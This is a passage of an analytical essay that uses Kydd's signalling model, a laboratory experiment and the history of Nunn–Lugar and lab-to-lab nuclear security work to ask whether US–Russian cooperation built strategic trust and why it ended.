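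When trust is low at the start, whether states cooperate depends on how much is at stake in their first interaction. If very little is at stake, some untrustworthy states cooperate too, giving up a small gain now for the chance to exploit a reassured rival later. If a great deal is at stake, even trustworthy states are afraid to cooperate. Within a range between these extremes, trustworthy states cooperate and untrustworthy ones defect, so each side learns whether the other is trustworthy.

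Kydd argues that there is always a range of first steps that a trustworthy state would risk but an untrustworthy one would not. Both lose equally if a rival exploits them, but only the untrustworthy state gives up something it wants by not exploiting its rival. Trustworthy states will therefore always accept somewhat more risk to cooperate. When trust is lower, the first step has to be smaller.

Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about one another, doubt that governments can find concessions in this range. They argue that a concession safe enough to make is usually one that a hostile state would make too. Kydd's argument is logically stronger, but the range narrows as trust falls, so the rivals who most need a well-chosen first step have the least room for error. An American president can only guess how much a hostile Kremlin would lose by scrapping fifty missiles.

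Historical evidence cannot easily settle the matter either, because the model allows several patterns of behaviour, and a scholar who picks the right assumptions about beliefs and preferences can fit almost any sequence of events to one of them.

### A laboratory test

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested the model on 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all of them undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions. For each game, a computer paired players at random and gave each one the incentives of either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy state. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was trustworthy, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds.

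Each game had two rounds. In the second, a trustworthy player earned $1 if both players cooperated, $0.67 for exploiting the partner, $0.33 if both defected and nothing if exploited. An untrustworthy player earned $0.67 if both cooperated and $1 for exploiting the partner, with the other payoffs unchanged. With these payoffs, the threshold for a single meeting was one half. The first round paid between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second. After the first round, players saw what their partner had done, guessed whether the partner was trustworthy, with a $0.50 prize for a correct guess, and said how confident they were.

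As Kydd predicted, cooperation was a stronger sign of trustworthiness when the stakes were higher. Fewer than 60% of the players who cooperated in the first round were trustworthy when that round was worth a fifth of the second, compared with nearly 85% when it was worth twice as much. Players' trust also rose more after cooperation at higher stakes. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to cooperate eventually when the first-round stakes were in the middle of the range.

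But trustworthy pairs cooperated much less than the model predicted. It predicted that they would always cooperate in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and starting trust. When the results for all levels of starting trust were pooled, the highest cooperation rate was just over 40%. Even with a two-thirds chance of a trustworthy partner, the rate peaked at 54%. With a one-third chance, trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80% of the time at medium stakes, which casts some doubt on Kydd's claim that low trust need not prevent reassurance.

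Caution cost the players money. When starting trust was high and the first round was worth 0.6 times as much as the second, players could expect to earn $0.91 if they cooperated in the first round and $0.65 if they defected. Among trustworthy players who had good reason to cooperate in the first round, those who defected guessed correctly about their partners 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated. Yoder and Haynes conclude that some people assume the worst even when the evidence does not justify it.

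The participants were undergraduates playing for a dollar, and experienced officials may reason better. But officials also have a harder task. The students knew the exact odds and payoffs and could see whether their partner had cooperated, whereas governments argue about all of these. I expect the direction of the results to carry over to governments better than the percentages. That direction is discouraging for threat reduction, because the safest first steps changed beliefs least.

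### Can decisions at home signal intentions abroad?

A useful signal of intentions is an act that is safe for a trustworthy state and unattractive to a hostile one. The political scientist Roseanne McManus and her coauthors argue that rivals can often find such a signal in domestic policy. According to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, they think domestic choices are often more useful than foreign policy actions such as arms cuts, because domestic choices help reveal a state's intentions without letting an untrustworthy rival take advantage.

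Gorbachev's reforms are the obvious case. In December 1986 he let the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov return from internal exile, and over the next two years he allowed much freer public debate. Gorbachev would have lost little if the United States had responded badly, since he wanted the reforms for their effects at home. A Soviet leader set on confrontation with the West would have been less likely to want them. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, later recalled that Sakharov's release had impressed some of the people most sceptical of Gorbachev.

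A rival can do little to exploit either a domestic reform or the plutonium project. But fewer hostile governments would choose the reform, so a rival learns more from it.

A government's domestic aims are only loosely linked to its foreign aims, however. Gorbachev's economic reforms were meant to make the Soviet Union stronger, so a suspicious American could reasonably have feared a richer and better-armed opponent. Domestic policies also don't have to be liberal to reassure another government. After the 1961 coup in South Korea, Washington worried about Park Chung-hee's communist past. His crackdown on communists reassured American officials because it suggested that he would side with the United States abroad.

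Goldfien, Joseph and McManus make the related argument that individual leaders' domestic choices may affect their international reputations as much as their past foreign policy does. The dissertation *Getting Your Message Across* argues that policymakers believe an adversary's reassurances when its leaders have risked their own political position by giving up some control over politics at home. A laboratory project rarely puts a president at that kind of risk. It might if relations soured and he had to defend the project against his own hardliners. Continuing the work could then reveal more about his intentions than starting it did.

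These arguments make the American and Soviet record harder to interpret. American seismologists went to Kazakhstan in the same year that Sakharov returned from internal exile. If American officials trusted Moscow more by 1988, Soviet domestic reforms may explain much of the change, so the seismologists' work would explain less of it.

### Osgood's unilateral steps

The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to overcome mutual distrust long before Kydd's model. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. He thought a single conciliatory act would achieve little because fear made each superpower dismiss the other's conciliatory acts as tricks.

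Under Osgood's scheme, one side announces that it intends to reduce tension and makes a small concession without waiting for a bargain. It says in advance what it will do, does it on schedule and makes it easy to check. It invites the rival to respond however the rival chooses, and continues for a while even if the rival doesn't respond. Throughout, it keeps enough force to retaliate against an attack. If the rival reciprocates, the next concessions can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the first side responds firmly, but only as much as it must to restore the status quo.

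President Kennedy's speech of June 10, 1963 is a favourite example. He announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. In August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests everywhere except underground. But negotiations had been under way for years, and the Cuban missile crisis of the previous October had frightened the American and Soviet governments, so the speech only partly explains the treaty.

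Osgood and Kydd agree on starting small but differ on what small steps can do. For Osgood, a patient series of them gradually reduces the rival's suspicion. In Kydd's model, a step is evidence of peaceful intentions only if a hostile state would have been less likely to take it, and a concession that leaves a country's forces intact may not meet that condition. Gorbachev's unanswered halt to nuclear testing fitted Osgood's scheme well. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. The cuts were also unilateral, but they were much harder to dismiss because a Soviet Union planning to invade Western Europe would have needed those divisions.

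Osgood's early steps may still be useful because they give the other side a chance to respond and can get a government's own officials and public used to concessions. But a government that stops at the small steps should not expect its rival to trust it on larger matters.

### What if intentions change?

Kydd's model is also limited by its assumption that a state stays the same kind throughout. In practice, a leader may die, lose an election or come to want different things, and a costly signal sent before the change is then poor evidence of the state's intentions afterwards.

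Even a small chance that a rival's intentions will change can erode trust. Suppose a trustworthy rival has a 5% chance each year of becoming untrustworthy, and untrustworthy rivals never reform. Without further signals, the belief of 0.72 that followed the costly act falls to 0.68 after one year and 0.65 after two, which is below the 0.67 required for the arms cuts. After ten years it is about 0.43.

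Offensive realists go too far when they take this as a reason never to rely on a rival's present goodwill. A government can look for new signals as the old ones age, and it can use a few years of good relations to take steps that are hard to reverse. After the two superpowers destroyed their missiles under the INF Treaty, a later leader who wanted them back would have had to build new ones, probably while the other side watched. Threat reduction has the same advantage, because dismantled warheads stay dismantled when a new president takes office.

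Intentions can also change for the better. Functionalists expect joint work to change what states want, and this is the effect they care about most. Kydd's model leaves it out, because in his game cooperation can only reveal what states already wanted. If twenty years of shared projects had made Russia's nuclear ministry less inclined to exploit the United States, the calculation above would not include that change.

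## How much trust did US–Russian nuclear security work create?

Over about twenty-five years, Russian officials let Americans into weapons laboratories, fuel stores and eventually warhead depots previously closed to all foreigners. Few rivals have done such sensitive work together for so long, so if technical cooperation can build strategic trust, historians should be able to find it here. Opening these sites may also be the best example in threat reduction of a signal that an insincere state would be unlikely to send.

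### From a test site to the weapons laboratories

In August 1988 Soviet scientists sat in a control room in Nevada while Los Alamos set off an underground nuclear explosion. A month later Americans attended a Soviet test in Kazakhstan. In this Joint Verification Experiment, the two sides tested ways to measure the size of each other's explosions. In 1990 the results helped both countries ratify the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits tests to 150 kilotons. Hecker recalled in a 2020 interview that he ate with the visitors after the Nevada test, and that one of them said the two countries should be doing joint science instead. The Arms Control Association reports that Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team, thought the real benefit was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists.

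In 1990 Mikhailov, later independent Russia's first minister of atomic energy, invited American weapons scientists to the secret cities where their Soviet counterparts worked, Physics Today recounts. It took Hecker until December 1991 to persuade the US energy secretary, James Watkins, to let the American laboratories respond. He argued that joint projects would make Soviet scientists less likely to sell their knowledge to other countries. The laboratory directors exchanged visits in February 1992.

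Watkins allowed only pure science, because the two governments were starting their own talks on nuclear security. Congress had just passed the Nunn–Lugar law, which set aside $400 million of the existing defence budget for work on the Soviet arsenal. Talmadge reports in *Striking a Balance* that only about $10 million of this went to protecting nuclear material. Kassenova and Dalton (2011) recall in *Celebrating 20 Years of Nunn-Lugar, With Questions About the Future* that critics in Congress expected the aid to free up Russian money for new nuclear weapons, while lawmakers in Moscow doubted American motives.

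### The breakthrough of 1994

The official talks went badly. American negotiators worked from talking points that several agencies had to approve, and they managed about one serious exchange every few months. The Russians would not admit they had trouble guarding their nuclear material, and they refused visits to any building that held plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the materials needed to make a bomb. In September 1993 the governments finally agreed on a model security system at Elektrostal, a fuel plant near Moscow. It would protect a production line for low-enriched uranium, which can't be used in a bomb, but not the thousands of kilograms of highly enriched uranium at the same plant.

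Meanwhile, people were stealing nuclear material. Matthew Bunn, who worked on the problem in the White House, describes several thefts in his chapter of Bidgood and Potter's *End of an Era* (2021). In 1992 a worker at one plant stole 1.5 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a little at a time without anyone noticing.

In April 1994 Charles Curtis, a new undersecretary of energy, told Hecker to approach the Russian laboratories directly about security. The scientists at Sarov, the Russian counterpart of Los Alamos, got Mikhailov's approval after a weekend of telephone calls. Within six weeks Hecker was in Sarov signing six contracts. By December the scientists had largely completed a modern security system for Building 116 of Moscow's Kurchatov Institute, which had kept enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb behind an overgrown fence. The whole effort cost less than $2 million.

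Talmadge gives several reasons for their speed. The scientists planned the project together in both languages, and half the equipment in the first demonstration was Russian. Each group then took the plan to its own government, which found it hard to reject something its own experts had already worked out. The Russians also involved officers of the Federal Security Service (FSB), the domestic successor to the KGB, early on, which made them less likely to block the work later. Personal trust mattered too. The director at Sarov was certainly taking a risk when he signed. One American remembered him pausing first, pen in hand, and imagined him thinking, "I'm taking a hell of a risk here."

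However, trust among the scientists does not explain the timing. By January 1994 they had already drafted a plan for joint security work, but they had little hope of using it until Curtis gave permission. Both governments were increasingly alarmed about theft, and the Russian institutes needed money. Bunn notes that the official talks sped up in the same year, but leaves open whether this was due to the laboratories' example, the growing alarm or a new American willingness to reciprocate. That summer a Russian deputy minister inspected plutonium security at Hanford, in Washington State, and an American team then visited the plutonium store at Mayak, in the Urals.

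### When officials took over

American spending on the work grew from $2 million in fiscal year 1994 to more than $100 million in 1997. By the end of 1996 the laboratories were working at nine Russian sites, five of which Talmadge rates as highly significant because of the material they held. The separate government programme reached 17 sites by 1997, but she rates only Mayak as highly significant and puts nine in the lowest category. This comparison favours the laboratories somewhat, because the government programme dealt mainly with civilian sites.

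In 1997 mid-level officials at the US Energy Department merged the two programmes and took control. They wrote standard designs for security upgrades without consulting the Russians, then froze or cancelled projects that did not match those designs. In 1999 they refused to sign new contracts at the six most sensitive sites in the Russian weapons complex unless Americans got more access. Russian law kept Americans out of the most secret buildings, and the two sides had already agreed on other ways to check the work there. Talmadge argues that these decisions damaged the trust the scientists had built, and that progress slowed even as the budget rose above $170 million a year.

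Her best evidence is a separate programme to secure the Russian Navy's nuclear fuel and warheads. A small group of scientists continued to run it, and the same Americans stayed with it. It received less than a tenth of the money between 1996 and 1999, but by 2001 it had begun upgrades at all the relevant fuel sites and 41 of 42 naval warhead sites.

The effect of the American takeover is hard to isolate because Russian controls tightened at the same time. Mikhailov resigned in 1998, Vladimir Putin became head of the FSB that year, and former FSB officials began to fill senior posts in the atomic energy ministry. The naval programme was also small enough to escape attention, and a powerful US senator protected the laboratory that led it. Energy Department officials also had reasonable complaints. Bunn reports that experts from three American laboratories had recommended four different computer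 systems for tracking nuclear material at one Russian site.

The Russians in the naval programme made all work conditional on keeping the same American team and Energy Department manager. This was a sensible way to protect trust between individuals, but it suggests the organisations did not yet trust each other.

### Bargaining over access

The Soviet Union had designed its nuclear security mainly to keep American spies out, and many FSB officials never accepted that Americans could help improve it. They claimed that foreign intelligence agencies were using scientific cooperation as cover. These warnings helped the FSB justify more control, but they were also plausible, because an engineer who inspects the fence around a warhead store also learns where the store is and how someone might get in. By about 2000, even Americans who had visited Russian sites many times faced a six-week wait for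 a visa.

The Americans wanted proof that the Russians had installed what the United States had paid for. In 1995 the laboratories agreed on a compromise they called "assurances", in which the Russians would supply photographs, videotapes and signed certificates from buildings that Americans could not enter. The Pentagon later reached its own arrangement for warhead depots, in which the two sides kept a camera in a locked box under joint seal. During an audit they opened the box and gave the camera to a Russian officer, who photographed the new equipment. The Americans could give him a unique object to include in the picture to prove that it was recent.

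The naval warhead work began in a Moscow bar in September 1998, when Byron Gardner, who led the American naval team, proposed to Admiral Nikolai Yurasov that they secure the Russian navy's warheads next. Gardner had no authority to make the offer. Yurasov thought the subject too sensitive for telephone or email, so he promised to consult the navy's commander and reply with one word, "da" or "nyet". He replied "da", and Gardner then had to explain the offer to the Energy Department. Gardner's team promised the Russians not to discuss the work with anyone outside the programme, even colleagues at their own laboratories.

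Other branches of the Russian military later joined in. William Moon, who managed warhead security projects for the Pentagon, reports in *The Story Behind U.S. Access to Russian Nuclear Warhead Storage Sites* (2021) that Americans had unprecedented access to warhead stores between 2003 and 2012. He says this was because the programme never aimed to gain access or intelligence.

If trust means accepting vulnerability, the Russian officials showed considerable trust. Rose Gottemoeller, a former US official who had supported the naval work, told The Foreign Service Journal (2007) that they had taken "some risks, in a national policy sense". The Americans also accepted some exposure by letting Russian experts visit nearly all the major facilities in the US weapons complex. But the procedures that made access possible also made it weaker evidence of trust. Even a hostile Russia could have agreed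 to let its own officer take photographs, because he would reveal very little. The later visits to warhead stores are stronger evidence, although Russia received equipment and money in return.

Another sign of trust would be a government asking for less checking over time, but the American record is mixed. In the late 1990s, the Pentagon relaxed its demands for access to warhead depots while the Energy Department increased its demands at the weapons laboratories.

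### The Kosovo pause

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over its conduct in Kosovo, and Russia broke off contacts with the United States. At the time, Moon spoke by phone every two weeks with Major General Vladimir Frolov of the 12th Main Directorate, the part of the Russian defence ministry that guards nuclear warheads. In his account for the Stanley Center, Moon says the calls were rather one-sided. The Americans shared what they could about contracts and progress, while the Russians mostly acknowledged the dates of coming meetings.

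The calls continued after the bombing started. Moon told Frolov that the American side would keep working. Frolov replied that Russia would cancel senior exchanges for three months and technical visits for one month, after which the technical teams could return. Moon passed this on to the Pentagon and the National Security Council, so officials there knew that the Russians planned to resume the work.

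Moon credits the relationship the two sides had built over more than four years, during which he had led more than seven technical trips. The annual budget had also grown from $3 million for the first project to more than $50 million. The relationship and the money probably both helped. Moon acknowledges that Frolov's directorate wanted the work to continue, and a general who trusted nobody in Washington might still have protected a programme of that size. But Frolov did not have to say how long the pause would last, and by saying so he made Russian behaviour more predictable in a crisis, which is valuable even without strategic trust.

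If Moon's account is right, the warhead programme lost one month of technical visits because of a war that Moscow strongly opposed. That year's argument over access did much more damage to the Energy Department's programme. How partners treat each other within a project can therefore matter more to joint work than political crises do.

### The Bratislava push

After September 11, 2001, both governments had new reasons to fear nuclear terrorism, but work in Russia remained slow. Bunn reports that the two countries improved security for less nuclear material in the two years after the attacks than in the two years before. American satellite photographs showed fallen trees across the fences of warhead depots. In early 2005 White House officials showed photographs of such weaknesses to Sergei Ivanov, the Russian defence minister, who was saying publicly that Russia had not lost a gram of weapons-grade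 material. After Ivanov returned to Moscow, the general in charge of the 12th Main Directorate confirmed that some of the American concerns were valid.

That February, at a summit in Bratislava, George W. Bush and Putin endorsed faster work and set an end-of-2008 deadline for the agreed upgrades. Putin's support removed many bureaucratic obstacles. The two sides largely met the deadline, and Russia added more buildings to the list.

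Surveillance and presidential orders explain this burst of progress better than trust does. But the general could have denied the problem, and Russian officials could have stopped at the original list. Their choices suggest they valued the joint work and had some confidence in the people doing it.

The practical results were large. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2022), by May 2013 the Nunn–Lugar programme had helped deactivate 7,616 warheads, destroy 33 ballistic missile submarines and improve security at 24 warhead storage sites. It had also supported 616 train shipments of nuclear weapons to safer storage or dismantlement. Even a sceptical article on the end of the work, the Washington Free Beacon's *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Cooperation Drawing to a Close*, estimates that the United States secured 400 tonnes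 of fissile material.

### How far can we rely on the participants?

Hecker gives much of the credit for avoiding disaster to patriotic Russian scientists, who endured terrible economic conditions without selling their skills, and to the relationships between the laboratories. His best example is from the old Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, where he learned that nuclear tests had left plutonium in tunnels and containers and that scavengers were digging for scrap metal. Only the Russians knew exactly what was there, and some of it could reveal how their weapons worked. In 1998 he raised the problem with his Russian colleagues, who agreed to discuss it and then got permission to help. The United States, Russia and Kazakhstan finished the work in 2012.

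Bunn thinks the Russians would probably not have taken this risk for someone they did not already know and trust. He is probably right, since they could have withheld the information they gave. But even here trust grew slowly. The Russians revealed only in the mid-2000s, after several joint projects at the site, that about 100 kilograms of plutonium in more sensitive forms still needed attention.

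Most of the evidence that this work built trust comes from people who did it. Hecker's book contains testimony from more than 100 of them. Moon ran projects, and Bunn helped shape American policy. Talmadge was not a participant, but she relied heavily on interviews with participants and acknowledges that some important figures refused to speak to her. Participants know things that outsiders cannot, but those who valued the work are the most likely to write about it.

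Weapons scientists need official clearance to publish, which further weakens the Russian testimony. Hecker's two Russian co-editors withdrew from the English edition after telling him that political circumstances no longer allowed a joint book. Bunn reports that many Russians, especially those outside the programme, resented it for treating their country as a weak recipient of aid. Participants' accounts are therefore good evidence of trust between colleagues but much weaker evidence of what the Russian government believed.

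### Did cooperation spread?

Cooperation spread to new organisations. After the demonstration at Building 116, the commander of the Russian Navy suggested that his service work with the Kurchatov Institute on security, possibly with American help. The work then expanded from reactor fuel to naval warheads, and the navy's experience encouraged other services to take part. This is the kind of spillover functionalists describe, because success at one site led people elsewhere to ask for the same help.

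American and Russian experts also removed highly enriched uranium from Soviet-supplied reactors in other countries, and in 2006 the two governments launched a global initiative against nuclear terrorism, which 89 states had joined by 2021. But nearly all of this work still concerned nuclear security. The National Academies' *Political Challenges to Cooperation on Nonproliferation* describes nonproliferation as one of the most active areas of the relationship. That is good for nonproliferation, but it may also mean that the two countries were doing less together in other areas.

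Iran is the most promising case outside the programme, but Russia's other motives are enough to explain its decision there without any trust from the earlier nuclear work. In 2010 Russia supported new UN sanctions against Tehran and cancelled the delivery of an air defence system. In another chapter of Bidgood and Potter, Hanna Notte finds that Moscow feared the dispute could lead to war, was frustrated with the Iranian government, and hoped that Washington would respond with concessions on missile defence, nuclear energy and Russia's bid to join the World Trade Organization.

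### Did either government lower its guard?

The boldest example of trust between the two countries came too early for Nunn–Lugar to have caused it. In the autumn of 1991, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons. Congress had not yet passed the Nunn–Lugar law, and the laboratory directors had not yet exchanged visits.

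In the years that followed, joint work did little to reassure Moscow about American power. Despite Russian objections, NATO admitted three former Warsaw Pact members in 1999 and seven more countries in 2004, including the three Baltic states. Hecker himself lists NATO expansion and the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty among Moscow's grievances. He adds that Russia came to rely more on nuclear weapons, partly because of such concerns.

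The dispute over the ABM Treaty offers more ambiguous evidence. Kenneth Luongo, who had led the Energy Department's task force on nuclear material, warned in Issues in Science and Technology's *Improving U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* that the dispute over missile defence could damage the joint programmes, but they survived. When George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the treaty, Putin called it a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia's security. His restraint may be evidence of trust, but Russia also had far more warheads than any planned American defence could stop, and Putin wanted better relations with Washington after September 11. By 2007 he was publicly attacking American conduct.

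The two governments also remained secretive about matters much closer to their joint work. At Helsinki in 1997, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed that their next arms treaty should make warhead stockpiles more transparent, but they never concluded that treaty. At the same summit, generals from the two countries agreed on a "quick fix" of fences and sensors for 50 Russian warhead sites. The United States later supplied equipment for another 73 sites and helped Russia build a computer system to track its warheads, yet the two governments never agreed to exchange full inventories. Their work on guarding warheads did little to change what either side would reveal about them. This secrecy does not prove hostility, since the United States kept the size of its own stockpile secret for most of this period.

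The plutonium store at Mayak is a similar case. The United States helped build it to hold 50 tonnes of plutonium from Russian weapons and wanted to confirm what went inside, but the two governments could not agree on how to monitor it. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Way Forward for US-Russian Nonproliferation Cooperation* still counts the store as a success on balance, because it would keep the plutonium safe. That judgement is fair, but if the two governments did not trust each other enough to agree on monitoring a store they both wanted, they were unlikely to trust each other enough to settle disputes over missile defence or NATO.

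American officials could be just as wary. During George W. Bush's first term, they insisted that Russia remain legally liable for anything that went wrong in the joint work, including deliberate sabotage by Americans. Because of this dispute, two programmes expired in 2003 and 2004, one of them an exchange between experts on warhead safety and security.

### Was trust ever the purpose?

Defenders of Nunn–Lugar can reply that these tests are unfair because the programme existed to prevent theft. *With Courage and Persistence*, Harahan's official history, describes its aim as helping to protect and dismantle vulnerable weapons and materials. Jack Caravelli, who ran the Energy Department's work from 1999 to 2002, told Talmadge that he did it because it served American interests, not "because we like the Russians."

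This is a good defence of the spending, since fences at nuclear sites can be worth funding even if they don't prevent disputes over NATO. But making it means giving up the larger claim that such cooperation builds strategic trust.

Trust still helped prevent theft. It helped the scientists move quickly in 1994 and Gardner open the way to naval warhead sites in 1998. It was less useful once the main work was done. By the early 2010s, major upgrades were complete at many sites and little money was left to spend there, and according to Bunn, Russian officials saw further American visits as mere "nuclear tourism".

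## Why did the US–Russian work end, and what survived it?

Russia withdrew from the joint work between 2010 and 2016, starting more than three years before it seized Crimea. It had already begun to leave by the time its officials were dismissing American visits as "nuclear tourism". The conflict over Ukraine ended most of the cooperation that was left, but it cannot explain why Russia started to leave.

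### From 2010 to the end of New START

In 2010 Russia announced that it would quit the International Science and Technology Center, which gave former Soviet weapons scientists grants for civilian research. According to *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation* (Roth, 2015), it had hinted at this since the early 2000s. Relations were otherwise good that year. The two presidents signed New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, and Russia backed the UN sanctions on Iran. In December Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation, agreed with the US Energy Department to study converting Russian research reactors to low-enriched uranium. The Americans would pay to develop the fuel and the Russians would support its manufacture.

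Nunn–Lugar was the next program to end. Its legal agreement was due to expire in June 2013, and Collina's *Nunn-Lugar Program's Future Uncertain* reports that Washington proposed an extension that Senator Lugar himself described as virtually identical to the existing text. On October 10, 2012, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said the Americans knew that Russia did not want another extension. In a milder statement, his ministry asked for "a more modern legal framework". According to TASS, a source in the ministry called the agreement "discriminatory" and said it took no account of how Russia had changed since the 1990s. American officials told a Moscow newspaper that their Russian counterparts gave as their reasons that they no longer needed the money and had state secrets to guard (RIA Novosti, *Russia Walks Out of Nunn-Lugar Agreement*).

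Three days before the deadline, the two governments agreed on a replacement, a protocol to a 2003 multilateral agreement on nuclear clean-up, which Moscow considered more equal. Work with Rosatom could continue, but Russia left its defence ministry out, which ended American help with warhead storage and transport. The protocol also did not cover dismantling missiles or chemical weapons.

After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the Obama administration cut off nearly all cooperation with Moscow but exempted work on nuclear security, arms control and nonproliferation that served American interests. That month it suspended the two governments' working group on nuclear energy and security. In May the Energy Department barred Russian scientists from research in its laboratories and American scientists from research in Russian ones. Department officials could still go to Russia, but only on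 national security business such as protecting nuclear material.

In October Russia told Washington it would stop taking part in the US-led nuclear security summits. At a meeting in Moscow in December, Russian officials ended most of the remaining work, including unfinished upgrades at eight Rosatom sites. The same month Congress withheld the $92.3 million the Energy Department had requested for securing nuclear material in Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *Most U.S.-Russian Nuclear Work Ends* (2015). Roth points out that money left over from earlier years could have kept much of the work going if Russia had allowed it.

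In a January 2015 statement, Rosatom blamed the Americans, complaining that Washington had cut off nuclear energy and science projects. It argued that such work "should not depend on situational changes of political environment" and offered to return to it "on the basis of equality, mutual benefit, and respect". Matthew Bunn discusses the statement in the Belfer Center's *Russia puts positive spin on nuclear security cooperation*.

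In October 2016 Russia suspended two more agreements, one under which each country would dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium and a 2013 agreement on nuclear and energy research. It also ended the 2010 agreement on reactor conversion. Hecker (2016) lists Vladimir Putin's conditions for reviving the plutonium deal, none of which concerned plutonium. The United States would have to reduce NATO's military presence in the countries that had joined since 2000, repeal a law imposing sanctions on Russian officials, and compensate Russia for the sanctions of 2014. Politics also affected the research agreement, although Rosatom had asked less than two years earlier for this kind of work to be kept apart from it. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia suspends cooperation agreement with the United States* reports the government's explanation that suspension would let Russia resume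 cooperation when "the general context of relations" justified it.

Little joint security work remained when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In February 2023, Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, whose on-site inspections had already stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia formally left the plutonium agreement in October 2025, and New START expired on February 5, 2026, without a successor.

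### Five explanations against the dates

Sharper rivalry explains the later withdrawals better than it explains the first, because Russia decided to leave the science centre during the "reset", Barack Obama's attempt to repair relations. By October 2012 relations had worsened. Putin had returned to the presidency amid protests that he blamed on foreign influence, and he had ordered the US aid agency out of Russia. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Why We Still Need to Cooperate with Russia on Nuclear Security* (2016) suggests that rejecting Nunn–Lugar may also have been a protest against American missile defences near Russia's borders. But in September 2013, three months after the old agreement lapsed, the two governments signed the agreement on nuclear and energy research. Russia is unlikely to have signed it if it simply wanted less to do with the United States.

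Russian resentment of the donor–recipient relationship fits this mixed record better. Americans paid for the work, did much of the planning and inspected the results, and Russian officials too often lacked an equal say in decisions about their own facilities. Between 2010 and 2013 Russia left two arrangements based on American aid and joined two in which it had a more equal role. It also proposed that the two countries apply their experience together elsewhere, as equal partners. In 2012 Washington offered an almost unchanged agreement, which can only have confirmed Russia's complaint. A State Department source said that the United States would consider a less discriminatory agreement with shared funding, but that there was no longer time to draft one.

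Still, many Russians had resented American aid since the 1990s, and their government had taken it anyway. By 2012, however, Russia's income had risen. *Brief Commentary on the Termination of the Nunn-Lugar Program* (Dvorkin, 2015), written by a retired Russian general who valued the work, places the refusal in Russia's "years of plenty". Vladimir Orlov, who headed a Russian research centre on nonproliferation, said at the time that the defence ministry and Rosatom had lost interest because Russia now paid for more of its own nuclear security. Functionalists expect organisations that benefit from joint work to defend it, but these two, among the most important in Russia, stopped doing so once they had another source of money.

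However, economic recovery cannot explain why Russia gave up American money in December 2014. By then oil prices had fallen sharply, the Russian economy was in trouble, and the United States was budgeting about $100 million a year for nuclear security and nonproliferation in Russia.

Russia's most secret sites were, broadly, the first to close to Americans, as one would expect if fear of spying drove the withdrawal. The defence ministry's warhead depots closed to them in 2013, and the weapons complex and the plants that process nuclear material in bulk followed in December 2014. Americans could still work with the civilian regulator and at the Kurchatov Institute, according to the Belfer Center's *Rebuilding U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation*. But the security service had the same fear when Americans had their best access to the depots. It probably prevailed later because the rest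 of the government had less reason to overrule it.

Wounded pride may also explain some of the talk about secrets. Dvorkin recalls that some high-ranking Russians called American access to military sites humiliating, and said the same about American monitors at the Votkinsk missile plant. The treaty that allowed those monitors gave Russia equivalent rights in the United States, where, Dvorkin notes, nobody seems to have felt humiliated.

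American linkage came too late to explain anything before 2014, but it is a stronger explanation for Russia's decision that December to cut off most of the security work. Washington had cancelled the energy and science projects that Russia valued and tried to keep the security work that it valued itself. Roth finds Russia's response "perhaps not surprising". When Moscow ended the reactor agreement in 2016, it cited the American suspension of April 2014 as one of its reasons. The work might have ended soon even without linkage. Russian agencies had already spent months delaying the move to the 2013 protocol, although many of the Rosatom projects were due to run until 2018. American linkage probably brought the end forward by a few years and gave Moscow a respectable reason for it.

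Russian experts argued more simply that the job was done. They were largely right about the equipment but less convincing about theft by employees. In 2015 Russian rules still did not require facilities to run the analyses that would reveal the loss of small amounts over a long period, as in the uranium theft of 1992. In 2010 the commander of a warhead storage site lost his post, reportedly accused of offenses that included stealing American money meant for security upgrades.

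The most likely explanation combines several of these causes. Russia had tolerated American supervision because it needed American money, and by 2012 it no longer needed the money. Old objections about status and secrecy then carried more weight, and the crisis over Ukraine ended most of the cooperation that remained. In terms of Kydd's model, Russia had less to gain from cooperating, so its departure is weak evidence that it trusted the United States less. Still, two decades of joint work had not built enough trust to keep Russia cooperating when it had less to gain.

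### Syria's chemical weapons

Three months after the Russian defence ministry left the Nunn–Lugar programme, the US and Russian governments took on a disarmament project in Syria during its civil war. If the programme had given them a lasting habit of cooperation, that habit should have been visible in the Syrian project.

On August 21, 2013, a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people. The United States blamed the Syrian government and prepared to bomb it. Russia, which along with Iran was President Bashar al-Assad's main foreign backer, offered instead to persuade him to give up his chemical weapons. On September 14, after three days of talks in Geneva, the Americans and Russians announced a plan to remove about 1,300 tons of chemicals. The Syrians moved them to the port of Latakia in about 200 truckloads, and ships took them out of the country. Russian and Chinese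 warships helped protect the operation. By August 2014 an American crew had neutralised the most dangerous chemicals at sea, aboard the *Cape Ray*.

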